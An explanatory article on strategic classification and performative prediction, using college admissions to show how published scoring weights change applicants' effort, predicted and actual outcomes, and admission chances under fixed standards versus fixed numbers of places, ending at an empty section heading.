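# Strategic classification and performative effects: how published selection rules change applicants' predicted outcomes and admission chances

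## What happens when a selection rule is made public

Colleges, lenders and employers often score applicants with a formula. When they publish the formula, applicants have a reason to work on whatever it counts, and their scores change. Their later performance and their chances of being selected may change too. Strategic classification is the study of selection rules under which people alter what they submit to get a better decision. It is part of a wider subject, performative prediction, which covers performative effects, the changes in people or outcomes caused by announcing or using a prediction about them.

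The standard example is a college that wants students who will earn good university grades. To forecast an applicant's grades, it multiplies their admission test score and average school grade by separate weights and adds the results. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) estimated such weights from the records of 1,000 students. The test was the SAT, which many American colleges use. Each SAT point added 0.0015 to the forecast college grade average, and each full point of high-school grade average added 0.5895. A hundred SAT points therefore count for about as much as a quarter of a school grade point. Once the college publishes the weights, any applicant can make this comparison and choose between a test-preparation course and more homework.

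An applicant's *covariates*, x, are the test score and school grades they submit. The *baseline*, b, is what those covariates would be if the applicant did not respond to the rule. The *published weights*, θ, are the numbers the college announces and uses to score applicants. The *causal weights*, θ\*, are the true effects of each covariate on later grades, with everything else held fixed.

Published and causal weights can differ because something like family background may help a student both on the test and at university. Students with high test scores will then do better at university even if raising a student's score wouldn't improve that student's results there, and a formula fitted to past records will give the test a positive weight. Harris and colleagues simulated this case, assuming causal weights of 0 for the test and 0.5 for school grades. They cite research in support of the zero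 but concede that it may be contentious.

### The order of moves

Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection*, took over this example and added the step where the college actually turns people away. With one college, events run as follows:

1. The college publishes its weights.
2. The applicant reads them, adjusts the covariates and submits them. The college never sees the baseline.
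3. The college computes the score and admits or rejects.
4. Later, the college sees how the students it admitted have done.

In step 2 the applicant weighs a higher score against the effort it takes, which leads to a simple formula for the response. The model assumes that applicants know the weights exactly and respond optimally. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, consider this unrealistic for most situations, since institutions usually keep their models private and people see only the results. A college that posts its two weights on its website comes about as close to the assumption as real life gets. Even then, some applicants will not respond, so Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, let only a fraction of people respond while the rest stay at their baseline.

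When a college publishes its selection rule and applicants then respond, the college is the leader in what economists call a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg. In the textbook version, the leader is a firm that commits to a production quantity, and its rivals see that quantity before choosing their own. The leader can predict how they will respond to each quantity and choose the one that is most profitable given that response. If applicants respond to weights θ by presenting covariates x(θ), the college should account for x(θ) when choosing θ. Ordinary statistical practice would instead fit θ to a fixed set of past applications.

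Going first helps a leader only if it cannot change its choice later. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, notes that the literature on these games treats the announcement as a source of "commitment power". Suppose the college announces a heavy weight on school grades to encourage studying. Once the applications are in, the studying is done, and the college might pick a better class with different weights. Applicants who expected the switch would have less reason to study. The models assume that the college scores applicants with the weights it announced.

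### Where the two ideas come from

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues introduced the term strategic classification in their 2015 paper of that name. *Strategic Classification* begins with the finding that children's success at school correlates with the number of books in their parents' home. An admissions office could use that number to select students until parents learned of it and bought books that nobody would read. The paper models this as a game between "Jury", who publishes a rule for accepting and rejecting, and "Contestant", who can change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he changes his features only if he can move from rejection to acceptance at a cost below 2.

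Jury's aim in this game is to classify people correctly by their *original* features. New books can only mislead her, because the model doesn't allow for a child benefiting from reading them. Later work dropped that restriction. Shavit and colleagues give the example of car insurers who charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course, which leads new drivers to take the course for the discount. If the course makes them safer, the insurer's formula stays accurate and the insurer pays for fewer accidents. In discussions of such cases, *gaming* means raising the forecast without raising the actual outcome, while *improvement* means raising the actual outcome.

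Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace performative prediction to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so defeats itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this need not happen. Suppose a forecast ŷ leads to an outcome R(ŷ), both between 0 and 1. At ŷ = 0 the outcome cannot be below the forecast, and at ŷ = 1 it cannot be above it. If R has no jumps, the two must be equal for some ŷ, and a forecaster who announces that value will be right. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however they affect the data, but are often undesirable.

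*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I promise", which perform an action by being spoken. The paper's central device is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the population of covariates and outcomes that the institution will face once it uses weights θ.

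Strategic classification specifies one form of D(θ), in which a person drawn from the original population chooses the covariates with the best balance of benefit and cost but keeps their original outcome. It is therefore a special case of performative prediction, which also includes effects that involve no strategy. For example, a bank that forecasts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely even though the borrower's covariates have not changed. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) studies this kind of shift in outcomes and notes that earlier work on learnability from samples had considered only strategic and adversarial changes to the inputs. The college example combines both kinds of shift, because applicants change their covariates, and changing a covariate with nonzero causal weight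 also changes the outcome.

Perdomo and colleagues judge a rule by the institution's average loss, usually its prediction error, on the population that results from using the rule. That measure doesn't include an applicant's chance of admission, which Vo and colleagues treat as a separate quantity.

### One applicant, three quantities

The *predicted outcome*, ŷ = x·θ, is the applicant's score, the sum of each covariate times its published weight. The *actual outcome*, y, is x·θ\* plus unobserved influences, such as how well the student settles in. The *admission chance*, ξ(θ), is the probability that the college admits an applicant with a given baseline after the applicant responds to the rule. An *admission function* converts the predicted outcome into that probability.

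The three need not move together. For example, an applicant might have a baseline 200 test points above the average applicant's and 0.2 grade points below it. The weights used here come from Harris and colleagues, and the other figures are invented. The applicant could spend a few free hours a week on a test course, which would add 100 test points but hurt schoolwork and lower grades by 0.1. Spending the same hours on schoolwork would raise grades by 0.1. Under the published weights, the course adds 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09 to the score and schoolwork adds only 0.06, so the applicant takes the course.

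The predicted outcome rises by 0.09. But with causal weights of 0 and 0.5, the actual outcome falls by 0.05, because the course did nothing for later grades and neglecting schoolwork lowered them.

The effect on the applicant's admission chance depends on how the college selects. If a higher score always improves the chance of admission, regardless of how many people reach it, the applicant's chance rises. But if places are limited and the typical applicant can take the course without neglecting school, the average score rises by 0.15 while this applicant's score rises by only 0.09. The applicant's lead over the average shrinks from 0.18 to 0.12, so they rank lower despite the higher score, and their admission chance falls.

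### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

A claim that a rule "lowers" someone's chance is counterfactual, because it compares the same applicant under two rules. The applicant's baseline and the unobserved influences stay the same, but effort changes in response to the rule. Comparing this year's applicants with last year's may not isolate this effect, since the two groups could differ in ways unrelated to the weights. Perdomo and colleagues make the same point in causal terms, where D(θ) describes what happens when someone intervenes to set the weights to θ. Nobody observes the same applicant under both rules, so the outcome under the other rule has to be estimated with a model or an experiment.

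The table shows the invented applicant in three situations. In the third, the college publishes the causal weights, and both this applicant and the typical one spend their free hours on schoolwork. All figures are in grade points relative to the average baseline, and the actual outcome leaves out unobserved influences.

| Situation | Predicted outcome | Actual outcome | Lead over the average score |
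|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, secret | +0.18 | −0.10 | +0.18 |
| Original weights, published | +0.27 | −0.15 | +0.12 |
| Causal weights, published | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The first and second rows compare keeping a rule secret with publishing it. The weights are the same in both, so every change comes from effort. The second and third rows compare publishing one rule with publishing another. Here the college weighs the same baseline differently, and applicants also put their effort elsewhere. The predicted outcome drops by 0.32 from the second row to the third. Only about 0.04 of that comes from effort, and the rest comes from the applicant losing credit for test points they already had.

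*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes a similar distinction, for software that advises decision-makers, between the effect of using a model at all and the effect of replacing one model with another. It also notes that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues does not cover the case without a model. D(θ) is therefore enough to compare two published rules, but comparing a published rule with a secret one requires a further assumption about what people do when they do not know the rule.

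The first row of the table rests on the simplest such assumption, that nobody responds. But Hardt and colleagues note that information about a secret rule can get out, and that outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. Applicants may well be responding to a guess about the rule, and a wrong guess can waste as much effort as a bad rule.

Institutions often defend secrecy, notably in credit scoring, by arguing that people would game a published rule. That argument can't be settled in general, because whether a college should publish its rule depends a good deal on which weights it would publish. In the table, publishing the original weights made this applicant's actual outcome worse than it was under secrecy, while publishing the causal weights made it better.

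A college can also keep its published weights and change how it treats students who sit a test twice. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models two such rules. The college either counts the better complete sitting or uses "superscoring", which combines the best mathematics score with the best verbal score, even from different days. Because superscoring lets students keep their best score in each section, they prepare less for the first sitting, and those who retake can concentrate on their weaker subject. In the model, superscoring always gives the higher expected score. When the gain from combining the best sections outweighs the loss from lighter preparation, submitted scores rise even though students put in less total effort and therefore learn less.

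Vo and colleagues' central result on admission chances also compares two published rules. One uses the causal weights, θ\*, and the other uses the *institution-optimal weights*, θ^AO, which maximise the average later outcome of the students the college admits. When the difference in an applicant's admission chance, ξ(θ\*) − ξ(θ^AO), is positive, the applicant has a lower chance because the college chose the weights that suit it best. Since both rules are published, a limit on how many applicants are in that position does not show whether they would have fared better under a secret rule.

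Vo and colleagues call such a reduction unjust, which assumes that the causal weights are the fair standard. That assumption is open to dispute, because the invented applicant ends up with better university grades under the causal weights than under the original ones but has a much lower chance of going to university. Causal weights also don't always give the most accurate forecast. If family background raises both test scores and later grades, a high test score still helps predict a student's grades, even if raising the score wouldn't improve them.

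## How applicants respond, and what it does to predicted and actual outcomes

Applicants can usually change a test score only indirectly, such as by taking a course or doing more homework. To predict the effect of a set of weights, a college needs to know which kinds of effort change which covariates, how hard that effort is for applicants, and how much they care about their score.

### The applicant's choice

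Harris and colleagues list an applicant's efforts in a vector, a, with one entry for each activity, such as test preparation or homework. The *effort conversion matrix*, E, turns effort into covariates. Its entry in row k and column j is the change in covariate k from one more unit of activity j. The applicant submits

x = b + Ea.

A single activity can raise one covariate and lower another.

Vo and colleagues assume that the applicant chooses a to maximise

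γŷ − ½‖a‖².

Here ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared efforts. The *response strength*, γ, measures how much the applicant values a higher predicted outcome relative to the cost of effort. Because the cost is squared, each extra hour of an activity is harder than the one before. The best response then follows in three steps:

1. Substituting x into the score gives ŷ = b·θ + a·(Eᵀθ). The vector Eᵀθ lists what one unit of each activity adds to the score.
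2. One more unit of activity j brings a benefit of γ(Eᵀθ)ⱼ. At the current level of effort it costs aⱼ.
3. The applicant adds effort until the two are equal, which gives a = γEᵀθ.

The baseline appears only in b·θ, which effort cannot change, so it does not affect the applicant's choice of effort. Strong and weak applicants with the same E and γ therefore do the same extra work. Vo and colleagues assume that applicants share E and γ, and concede that this may miss important differences between individuals.

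Differences in E have a large effect on predicted outcomes. Suppose an hour of coaching adds 2 units to one applicant's test score and 4 units to the score of another, who has a better tutor. The published weight on the test is 0.5, γ is 1, and coaching doesn't affect grades. The applicant with the better tutor then puts in twice as many hours, and their predicted outcome rises by 4, compared with 1 for the other applicant. Harris and colleagues prove that such gaps, between applicants with the same causally relevant baseline and the same ability to improve it, can be arbitrarily large when the published weights differ from the causal ones. The gaps disappear under the causal weights. In this example, the causal weight on the test would be zero, and neither applicant would get coaching.

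### What publication changes

Suppose, as before, that nobody responds to a secret rule, so that applicants submit x = b. Publishing θ then changes their covariates by Ea = γEEᵀθ. To get the change in the predicted outcome, multiply by the published weights:

change in ŷ = γθᵀEEᵀθ = γ‖Eᵀθ‖².

This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. It is zero only when no activity affects the score.

For the actual outcome, multiply the same change in covariates by the causal weights instead:

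change in y = γθᵀEEᵀθ\*.

This can be positive or negative. The formula multiplies what each activity adds to the score by what it adds to the later outcome, then sums over all activities. An activity that improves both increases the total, while one that improves the score but harms the outcome reduces it. When θ = θ\*, the two formulas are identical, so the forecast rises by as much as real performance.

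In a simple example, both covariates are measured in standard deviations and the only activity is a test course. Each unit of the course raises the test score by 2 and lowers grades by 1. The published weights are 0.5 for each covariate, while the causal weights are 0 for the test and 0.5 for grades. A unit of the course adds 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the weighted score, so with γ = 1 the applicant takes 0.5 units. The test score rises by 1 and grades fall by 0.5. The predicted outcome therefore rises by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, while the actual outcome falls by 0.25.

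The table keeps the same applicant and the same course but varies the weight on the test.

| Published weights (test, grades) | Effort on the course | Test score | Grades | Predicted outcome | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.25, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Effort is negative in the last row, where the college publishes the causal weights. This makes sense only if applicants were already doing some test preparation that they can now drop in favour of schoolwork. If they were doing none, they would stay at their baseline.

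The forecast can also correctly predict the effect of extra effort under weights other than θ\*. Shavit and colleagues show that the weights for which the predicted and actual changes are equal form an ellipse. The forecast understates how much the extra effort improves outcomes for weights inside the ellipse and overstates it for weights outside.

Among weight vectors of a given length, the gain in actual outcomes is largest when θ points in the direction of EEᵀθ\*, rather than that of the causal weights θ\*. In the example, that direction is (−1, 0.5). The weight on the test is negative because penalising test scores deters people from taking the course. With weights of the same length as θ\*, this rule would raise the actual outcome by 0.56, compared with 0.25 under θ\*. But it might select badly, since a high test score can be a sign that a student will do well for other reasons.

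The length of the weight vector has to be fixed because applicants in this model value the score itself. Doubling both weights would double their effort without changing how the college ranks any two baselines. Without a fixed length, the college could get as much effort as it liked by announcing larger weights.

### Gaming and improvement

The top row of the table shows gaming, because the applicant's response to those weights raises only the forecast. The bottom row shows improvement, because the response also raises the actual outcome.

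*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes improvement from gaming across a whole population. It subtracts the average outcome without any response to a rule from the average outcome after people respond. If the difference is positive, the rule incentivises improvement. Otherwise the paper classes the rule as incentivising gaming, even if nobody responds to it. In the linear model the difference is γθᵀEEᵀθ\*. Where applicants differ in E, the difference can be positive even though some of them game, so the paper also gives a definition for individuals.

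Both versions are counterfactual, so past records may not be enough to tell which kind of response a rule will produce. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or good engineers may be more likely to contribute. Either way, the company's records would show skilled people contributing more. Rewarding contributions raises skill only if contributing makes people better engineers.

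Checking whether a rule relies on covariates with no causal effect can both miss gaming and flag it where there is none. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the rule scores only a non-causal covariate, but the easiest way to raise it involves raising a causal one too. In the college example, this would happen if preparing for the test also taught mathematics that raised school grades. Applicants would prepare to raise their test scores, which have no effect of their own on university results, but the preparation would also improve those results.

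Shavit and colleagues give an example of the opposite failure, in which a car insurer can see whether a customer has a motorcycle licence but not how defensively they drive. Both reduce accident costs, each with a causal weight of 1. But learning to ride a motorcycle also makes people more reckless and lowers defensive driving by 2. If the insurer rewards the licence at its true weight, with γ = 1, the customer's predicted outcome rises by 1 and the actual outcome falls by 1. The result that predicted and actual outcomes move together under θ\* therefore assumes that applicants' effort changes nothing outside the formula that affects the outcome. In college admissions, that effort might also affect applicants' sleep and mental health.

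### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

A college that wants improvement has to know at least whether θᵀEEᵀθ\* is positive, and θ\* describes causal effects. Miller and colleagues prove more generally that anyone who could always design rules that produce improvement could also find out what causes what.

They begin with a set of variables and suppose that somebody already knows which pairs are directly linked, but not which way the causation runs. They also suppose a procedure that receives data, a target outcome and the costs of changing each variable. It returns a rule that incentivises improvement, or reports that none exists. To find the direction of a link between, say, homework and grades, proceed as follows:

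1. Tell the procedure that grades are the outcome to improve.
2. Set the costs so that people can change homework for free, while changing anything else costs more than any reward is worth.
3. If homework affects grades, some change in homework will raise them, so the procedure must return a rule.
4. If grades affect homework instead, no change in homework can raise grades, so the procedure must report failure.

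The answer reveals the direction of that link, and repeating the exercise for each link reveals all the directions. Statisticians generally cannot recover these directions from observational data alone, so a procedure that always succeeds must use some other causal information.

The proof assumes that whenever one variable affects another, some change in the first raises the average of the second. This assumption would fail if, for example, extra homework helped half of all students and hurt the other half equally. Homework would then affect grades, but the college couldn't raise the average grade by changing the amount of homework.

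The theorem also concerns only procedures that work in every case, so a particular college may still find a good rule by luck or know from experience that homework helps. Miller and colleagues say that their results are not hardness results as such. Shavit and colleagues point out that a college can also gather experimental data by publishing a new rule and watching what happens. The theorem does rule out the common shortcut of fitting a formula to past records and assuming that whatever predicts success will also produce it when rewarded.

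### When only passing counts

Applicants in the linear model want the highest score they can get, but real applicants mostly want to be admitted. If the college admits everyone whose score reaches a published cutoff, c, an applicant gains nothing from points above c or from extra points that still leave the score below it.

Let b now stand for the applicant's baseline score, e for the points that one unit of effort adds, and v for the value of admission. The cost of effort is still ½a². Someone below the cutoff needs (c − b)/e units of effort to reach it, at a cost of ½((c − b)/e)². This is worth paying if it is no more than v, or equivalently if

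c − b ≤ e√(2v).

Applicants within this distance move exactly to the cutoff. Everyone else does not move, either because they have already passed or because they are too far away for the effort to be worthwhile. Doubling the return to effort doubles the distance applicants will move, but doubling the value of admission increases it by only about 41%.

For instance, let baseline scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let c = 1, e = 1 and v = 0.5. Applicants will then raise their scores by up to 1 to reach the cutoff. About 16% pass without responding. Another 34%, whose baselines lie between 0 and 1, move up to exactly the cutoff, which raises the share who pass to 50% and leaves nobody between 0 and 1. The weaker half of the applicants do nothing. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita,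 2026) addresses this kind of problem with methods for setting targets that people can reach, so that more of them improve.

With several activities, the return to effort is e = ‖Eᵀθ‖, and the way to gain points with the least effort uses the activities in the same proportions as before. Whether applicants who respond game or improve therefore still depends on the sign of θᵀEEᵀθ\*. The cutoff only changes who responds and how much effort they make. In the worked example with weights of 0.5 each, an applicant who gains 0.4 points to pass loses 0.4 in actual outcome. The odd effect of doubling the weights also disappears, because nobody's choice changes when the weights and the cutoff double together.

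The mix of activities does depend on the shape of the cost. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each covariate has a constant cost per unit. Applicants close enough to the cutoff still move exactly onto it, but each puts all their effort into the covariate with the highest ratio of weight to cost. A small change in the weights can then switch everyone from test preparation to schoolwork.

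In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt argue that the cutoff model describes real populations poorly. They prove that if anyone responds, the model must produce a sudden jump in the distribution of covariates and an empty region below the cutoff. Letting costs differ between people doesn't remove the jump. Yet American credit scores from 2003 show no jump at 620, a cutoff that lenders commonly used for their best rates. Scores on New York's school exit exams did show jumps, but these came from teachers raising scores just over the cutoff while marking, and they disappeared after the state reformed its grading.

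The exam case suggests that scores bunch at a cutoff when someone who knows the cutoff can adjust them to the exact point, as the teachers could. Students preparing for a test don't have that control. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model of "noisy response," in which each person reacts to a slightly wrong version of the rule, so scores spread out around the cutoff instead of piling up on it. A college that admits by cutoff should probably expect the most extra effort from applicants near the cutoff, but not a spike of identical scores.

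### Where to put the cutoff if applicants can improve

If all responses were gaming, the college could cancel their effect on who gets in by raising the cutoff by e√(2v). Applicants whose baselines passed the old cutoff would find it worthwhile to reach the new one, and nobody else would. In the numerical example, the cutoff would move from 1 to 2, and the same 16% would get in. But most of them, those with baselines between 1 and 2, would need extra effort to get a place they would previously have got without it. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, within a broad class of models, planning for perfectly informed applicants leads to the rule that places the greatest burden on qualified people.

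Genuine improvement by applicants weakens the case for raising the cutoff as far as gaming alone would justify. For a single covariate, Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the cutoff that produces the fewest errors lies between the one that ignores applicants' responses and the one that treats them all as gaming. They also prove that, with several covariates, a college that doesn't know how much applicants will improve does at least as well with the gaming-proof rule as with the rule that ignores responses.

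One paper used four real datasets and one synthetic one to test a training method that takes into account that people can improve, and it simulated how they would respond. On American census data about income, a standard classifier led 4,091 people to change their covariates, and 1,330 of them improved from a negative to a positive outcome. The new method led only 2,640 people to change, but 2,310 of them improved, and the error rate fell from 40.6% to 6.4%. The paper assumes that someone who raises a covariate becomes as likely to succeed as people who already had the higher value. In the college example, a coached applicant would do as well at university as someone who earned the same test score without coaching. This assumption fails when family background drives both test scores and university performance, so we can learn little from the results about colleges whose formulas reward the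 wrong things.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes covariates that cause the outcome from those merely correlated with it. School grades illustrate its main result. Suppose that everyone with grades below 2 fails at college, everyone with grades of 3 or above succeeds, and in between success depends on family background, which the college can't see. The college ignores test scores and sets a cutoff of 3 on grades. If everyone between 2 and 3 finds it worthwhile to reach 3 by actually learning more, then everyone the college admits will succeed and everyone it rejects would have failed, even though it can't see family background. The rule also stays free of errors if applicants become more determined, because anyone who reaches 3 from below 2 will succeed too.

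This assumes that background stops mattering above some level of grades. Góis and colleagues also study the case where background always matters somewhat and the college trains its rule on records from before anyone responded. They measure loss with a penalty that is larger when a wrong forecast was more confident. In this case, average loss has an upper limit if the rule uses only causal covariates, but not if it also uses correlated covariates, because applicants can change those without changing their prospects. The causal rule still leaves out useful information, so it may forecast worse if few people respond. In simulations, as applicants became willing to spend more, the best rule put less weight on the correlated covariate and eventually none.

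Under the paper's assumptions, a college that anticipates applicants' responses sets a tougher standard. Góis and colleagues prove that applicants lose on average if they care only about getting in and the effort it takes. But if being admitted and then failing also harms them, they gain on average when that harm exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the average extra effort plus the average value of lost places per applicant, divided by the share of applicants who avoid being admitted and then failing. For example, measure effort and harm on a scale where a place is worth 1. If the tougher rule raises average effort by 0.02, makes 5% of applicants lose their place and saves 10% from being admitted and then failing, the threshold is (0.02 + 0.05)/0.10 = 0.7. Applicants are then better off on average if the harm from failing at university is more than 70% of what getting in is worth.

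## Admission chances under a fixed standard and under a fixed number of places

How a higher score affects an applicant's chances depends on whether the college admits everyone who reaches a set standard or fills a fixed number of places. Everyone who reaches the standard in a driving test passes, so if a thousand more people learn to drive well enough, they all get a licence. A college with 500 places admits about 500 students however well the applicants do. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, call the first arrangement a fixed threshold and the second a fixed selection rate.

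### From a score to a chance

The admission function, δ, gives the probability of admission at each predicted outcome. Vo and colleagues assume that it has two properties. It is *monotone*, which means that a higher score never lowers the chance. It is also *Lipschitz*, which means that the chance changes at most L times as fast as the score, for some fixed number L:

|δ(ŷ) − δ(ŷ′)| ≤ L|ŷ − ŷ′|.

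Suppose a college rejects everyone with a forecast grade average below 2, admits everyone above 4, and raises the chance of admission linearly in between. Under this rule, L is 0.5, so an applicant whose forecast drops by 0.1 loses at most 5 percentage points of admission chance.

Under a hard cutoff, the chance of admission is monotone in the score but not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a single score. Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, smooth out the jump by assuming that students can choose how much to study but can't fully control their exam results. The submitted score is the score a student aims for, m, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. With a cutoff c, the student is admitted with probability Φ((m − c)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This probability rises fastest at m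 = c, where the slope is about 0.4/σ, so the Lipschitz constant L is about 0.8 when σ = 0.5.

Lu and Smits prove that when the number of places is fixed, making the assessment less noisy never lowers the average quality of the people selected. Under a fixed standard, less noise can lower the average, because a more precise test may let in more people who are only just good enough. If quality and noise are normally distributed and independent, the average falls only if more than about 80% of candidates would pass a perfectly accurate test.

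### What publication does to chances

In the linear model, applicants' responses to a published rule never lower their scores. So under a fixed standard, where the college does not change its monotone admission function, every applicant's chance of admission rises or stays the same, and the college admits more people.

With limited places, the admission function depends on the pool of applicants. Vo and colleagues define *ranking selection* as a rule under which an applicant's chance equals the share of applicants who score no higher. Someone who outscores 90% of the others gets in with probability 90%. Colleges more often admit everyone above a certain rank, as the paper's simulations do by admitting the top half. Under either rule, if all applicants have the same E and γ, their scores all rise by the same amount, so their ranks and chances of admission stay the same.

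In the linear model, the effort still reduces each applicant's utility by ½γ²‖Eᵀθ‖². Any applicant who stopped alone would fall behind the others. The effort is wasted unless it also improves applicants' actual outcomes.

*The Race for Elite Destinations* (2026) models this problem for families in Korea, where a fixed share of children get the places that parents want most. Each family treats the cutoff as fixed, although it depends on what all the families do. A planner who wanted to keep the same children in the same places would eliminate the effort common to all families, because children learn nothing from it and it doesn't change who gets in. In the model, the burden of competing also affects whether parents have another child.

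If all applicants respond equally, their ranking is certain to stay the same only when the college publishes the weights it was already using in secret, because new weights can change how applicants rank even before they respond.

### When only half the applicants can respond

Suppose that baseline scores are standard normal and a college admits half of its applicants, so the cutoff is 0. The college then publishes its rule. At every baseline score, half the applicants can add 1 to their score, perhaps because they can afford a tutor, and the other half can't add anything.

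Scores in the first half now centre on 1, while those in the second half still centre on 0. To keep admitting half of all applicants, the college has to move the cutoff to 0.5, midway between the two. Applicants who can respond get in if their baseline is above −0.5, which is true of 69% of them. Those who can't respond need a baseline above 0.5, which only 31% have. These percentages are averages over each half. With a hard cutoff, an applicant with a known baseline has a chance of either 0 or 1.

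| Situation | Cutoff | Chance of those who can respond | Chance of those who can't | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule secret, nobody responds | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rule published, fixed standard | 0 | 84% | 50% | 67% |
| Rule published, fixed number of places | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 50% |

If the standard is fixed, tutored applicants gain and the others lose nothing, but if the number of places is fixed, every place a tutored applicant gains comes from someone without a tutor. Untutored applicants with baselines between 0 and 0.5, about 19% of their half, lose their places. Tutored applicants in the same range are admitted under both the secret and the published rule, but under the published rule they need the tutor to get in.

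As more applicants become able to respond, those who respond gain less and those who can't lose more. If only 10% of applicants can add a point, their chance of admission rises to 82% and everyone else's falls only to 46%. If 90% can, their chance rises only to 54%, while that of the remaining 10% falls to 18%.

The moving cutoff also undermines advice to rejected applicants. Such advice, which computer scientists call "algorithmic recourse", tells people the least demanding change that would reverse a decision. In the example, a college might tell someone who scored −0.6 that another 0.6 points would be enough. But if everyone who can add a point does so, the cutoff rises to 0.5, and this applicant still falls short at 0.4 after adding a full point. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes choosing which rejected applicants to advise, and what score to tell them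 to aim for, to account for this shift. In experiments, personal targets made the advice more reliable but required more effort from applicants. A common target generally offered a better trade-off between reliability and effort when low or medium reliability was enough.

*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) finds the same failure when many applicants seek places at several institutions with limited capacity. In its experiments, small changes to the institutions' capacities brought applicants' welfare close to the best a central planner could achieve. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) models the competition over time and finds that people can settle into fixed strata, with limits on how far they can move up.

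### Ranks that survive unequal effort

The ranking can stay the same even when applicants put in different amounts of effort. In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2022) assume that an applicant's score is their skill multiplied by a function of their effort, and that a given amount of effort is equally burdensome for everyone. The college announces an admission probability for each rank, and these probabilities must average to the share of applicants it has places for. Each applicant then chooses their best level of effort given everyone else's.

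Liu and colleagues prove that in equilibrium every applicant has the same chance of admission as if the college had ranked them by skill alone. If reaching a certain score is worthwhile for one applicant, it is also worthwhile for anyone more skilled, who needs less effort to reach it. Applicants who get in work just hard enough that those ranked below them would be worse off if they tried to catch up.

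This can use up much of the value of a place. In the paper's illustrations, skill is spread evenly from 0 to 2, the score is skill times the square root of effort, effort e has a cost of e², and a place is worth 1. If the college takes the top 20%, the strongest applicant below the line has a skill of almost 1.6 and would be willing to put in up to 1 unit of effort for a place. That would give a score of almost 1.6, so everyone admitted has to score 1.6. For the weakest of them, the cost of effort equals the value of the place. The average cost among everyone admitted is 65% of that value.

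Suppose the college holds a lottery among the top 40% and gives each of them a 50% chance of admission. Applicants will make less effort for a 50% chance than for a certain place, so the score needed to enter the lottery is only about 1.01. Effort uses up 39% of the total value of the places. The college does worse, because the average score of its new students drops by 37%. But twice as many applicants make an effort, and the average score of all applicants rises from 0.32 to 0.40.

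These figures fit the paper's general results. Among rules with a single cutoff and an equal chance for everyone above it, more randomness never hurts applicants on average and never helps the college. A more complicated lottery, with three levels of admission chance, can help the college if a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest. It can push those few to compete harder and give the college higher-scoring students than admitting the top scorers would. These results assume that applicants benefit from effort only through a better chance of admission. Where studying also helps students later, a rule that makes them study less reduces that benefit, and the paper's measure of applicant welfare doesn't count the loss.

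Liu and colleagues also consider two equally skilled groups, one of which gets lower scores for the same effort because, for instance, its schools have fewer resources. Suppose its scores are 20% lower and the other figures stay as they were. When the college takes the top 20%, it admits 29% of the advantaged group and 11% of the disadvantaged group. With the lottery, it admits 23% and 17%. Disadvantaged applicants who are skilled enough to qualify also have to work harder than equally skilled applicants in the other group.

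Sahoo and Wager object that assuming all applicants are equally able to respond is very strong, since richer students can more easily pay for tutoring. The version with two groups only partly addresses this objection, because the disadvantage in it scales down the whole score. Two applicants who would score the same at one level of effort would therefore score the same at every level. The model cannot represent two students who score the same until one of them hires a tutor, as happened in the worked example.

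In Sahoo and Wager's model, students differ in their baseline and in how hard it is for them to change it. Students respond to last year's cutoff, and the college then sets this year's cutoff to fill its places. The cutoff may swing up and down. If last year's was within reach, many students work to reach it, which pushes this year's up. The next year's students may find the higher cutoff too far away and give up, which brings it down again. The paper proves that the cutoff settles if exam results are noisy enough, because students who are unsure of their result react less sharply to the cutoff. As motivation, it cites research showing that mathematics SAT scores of students admitted to top American colleges rose steadily between 1986 and 2003. That fits a cutoff driven up by students' responses, though stronger applicants would produce the same trend.

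### Who pays when the college raises its standard

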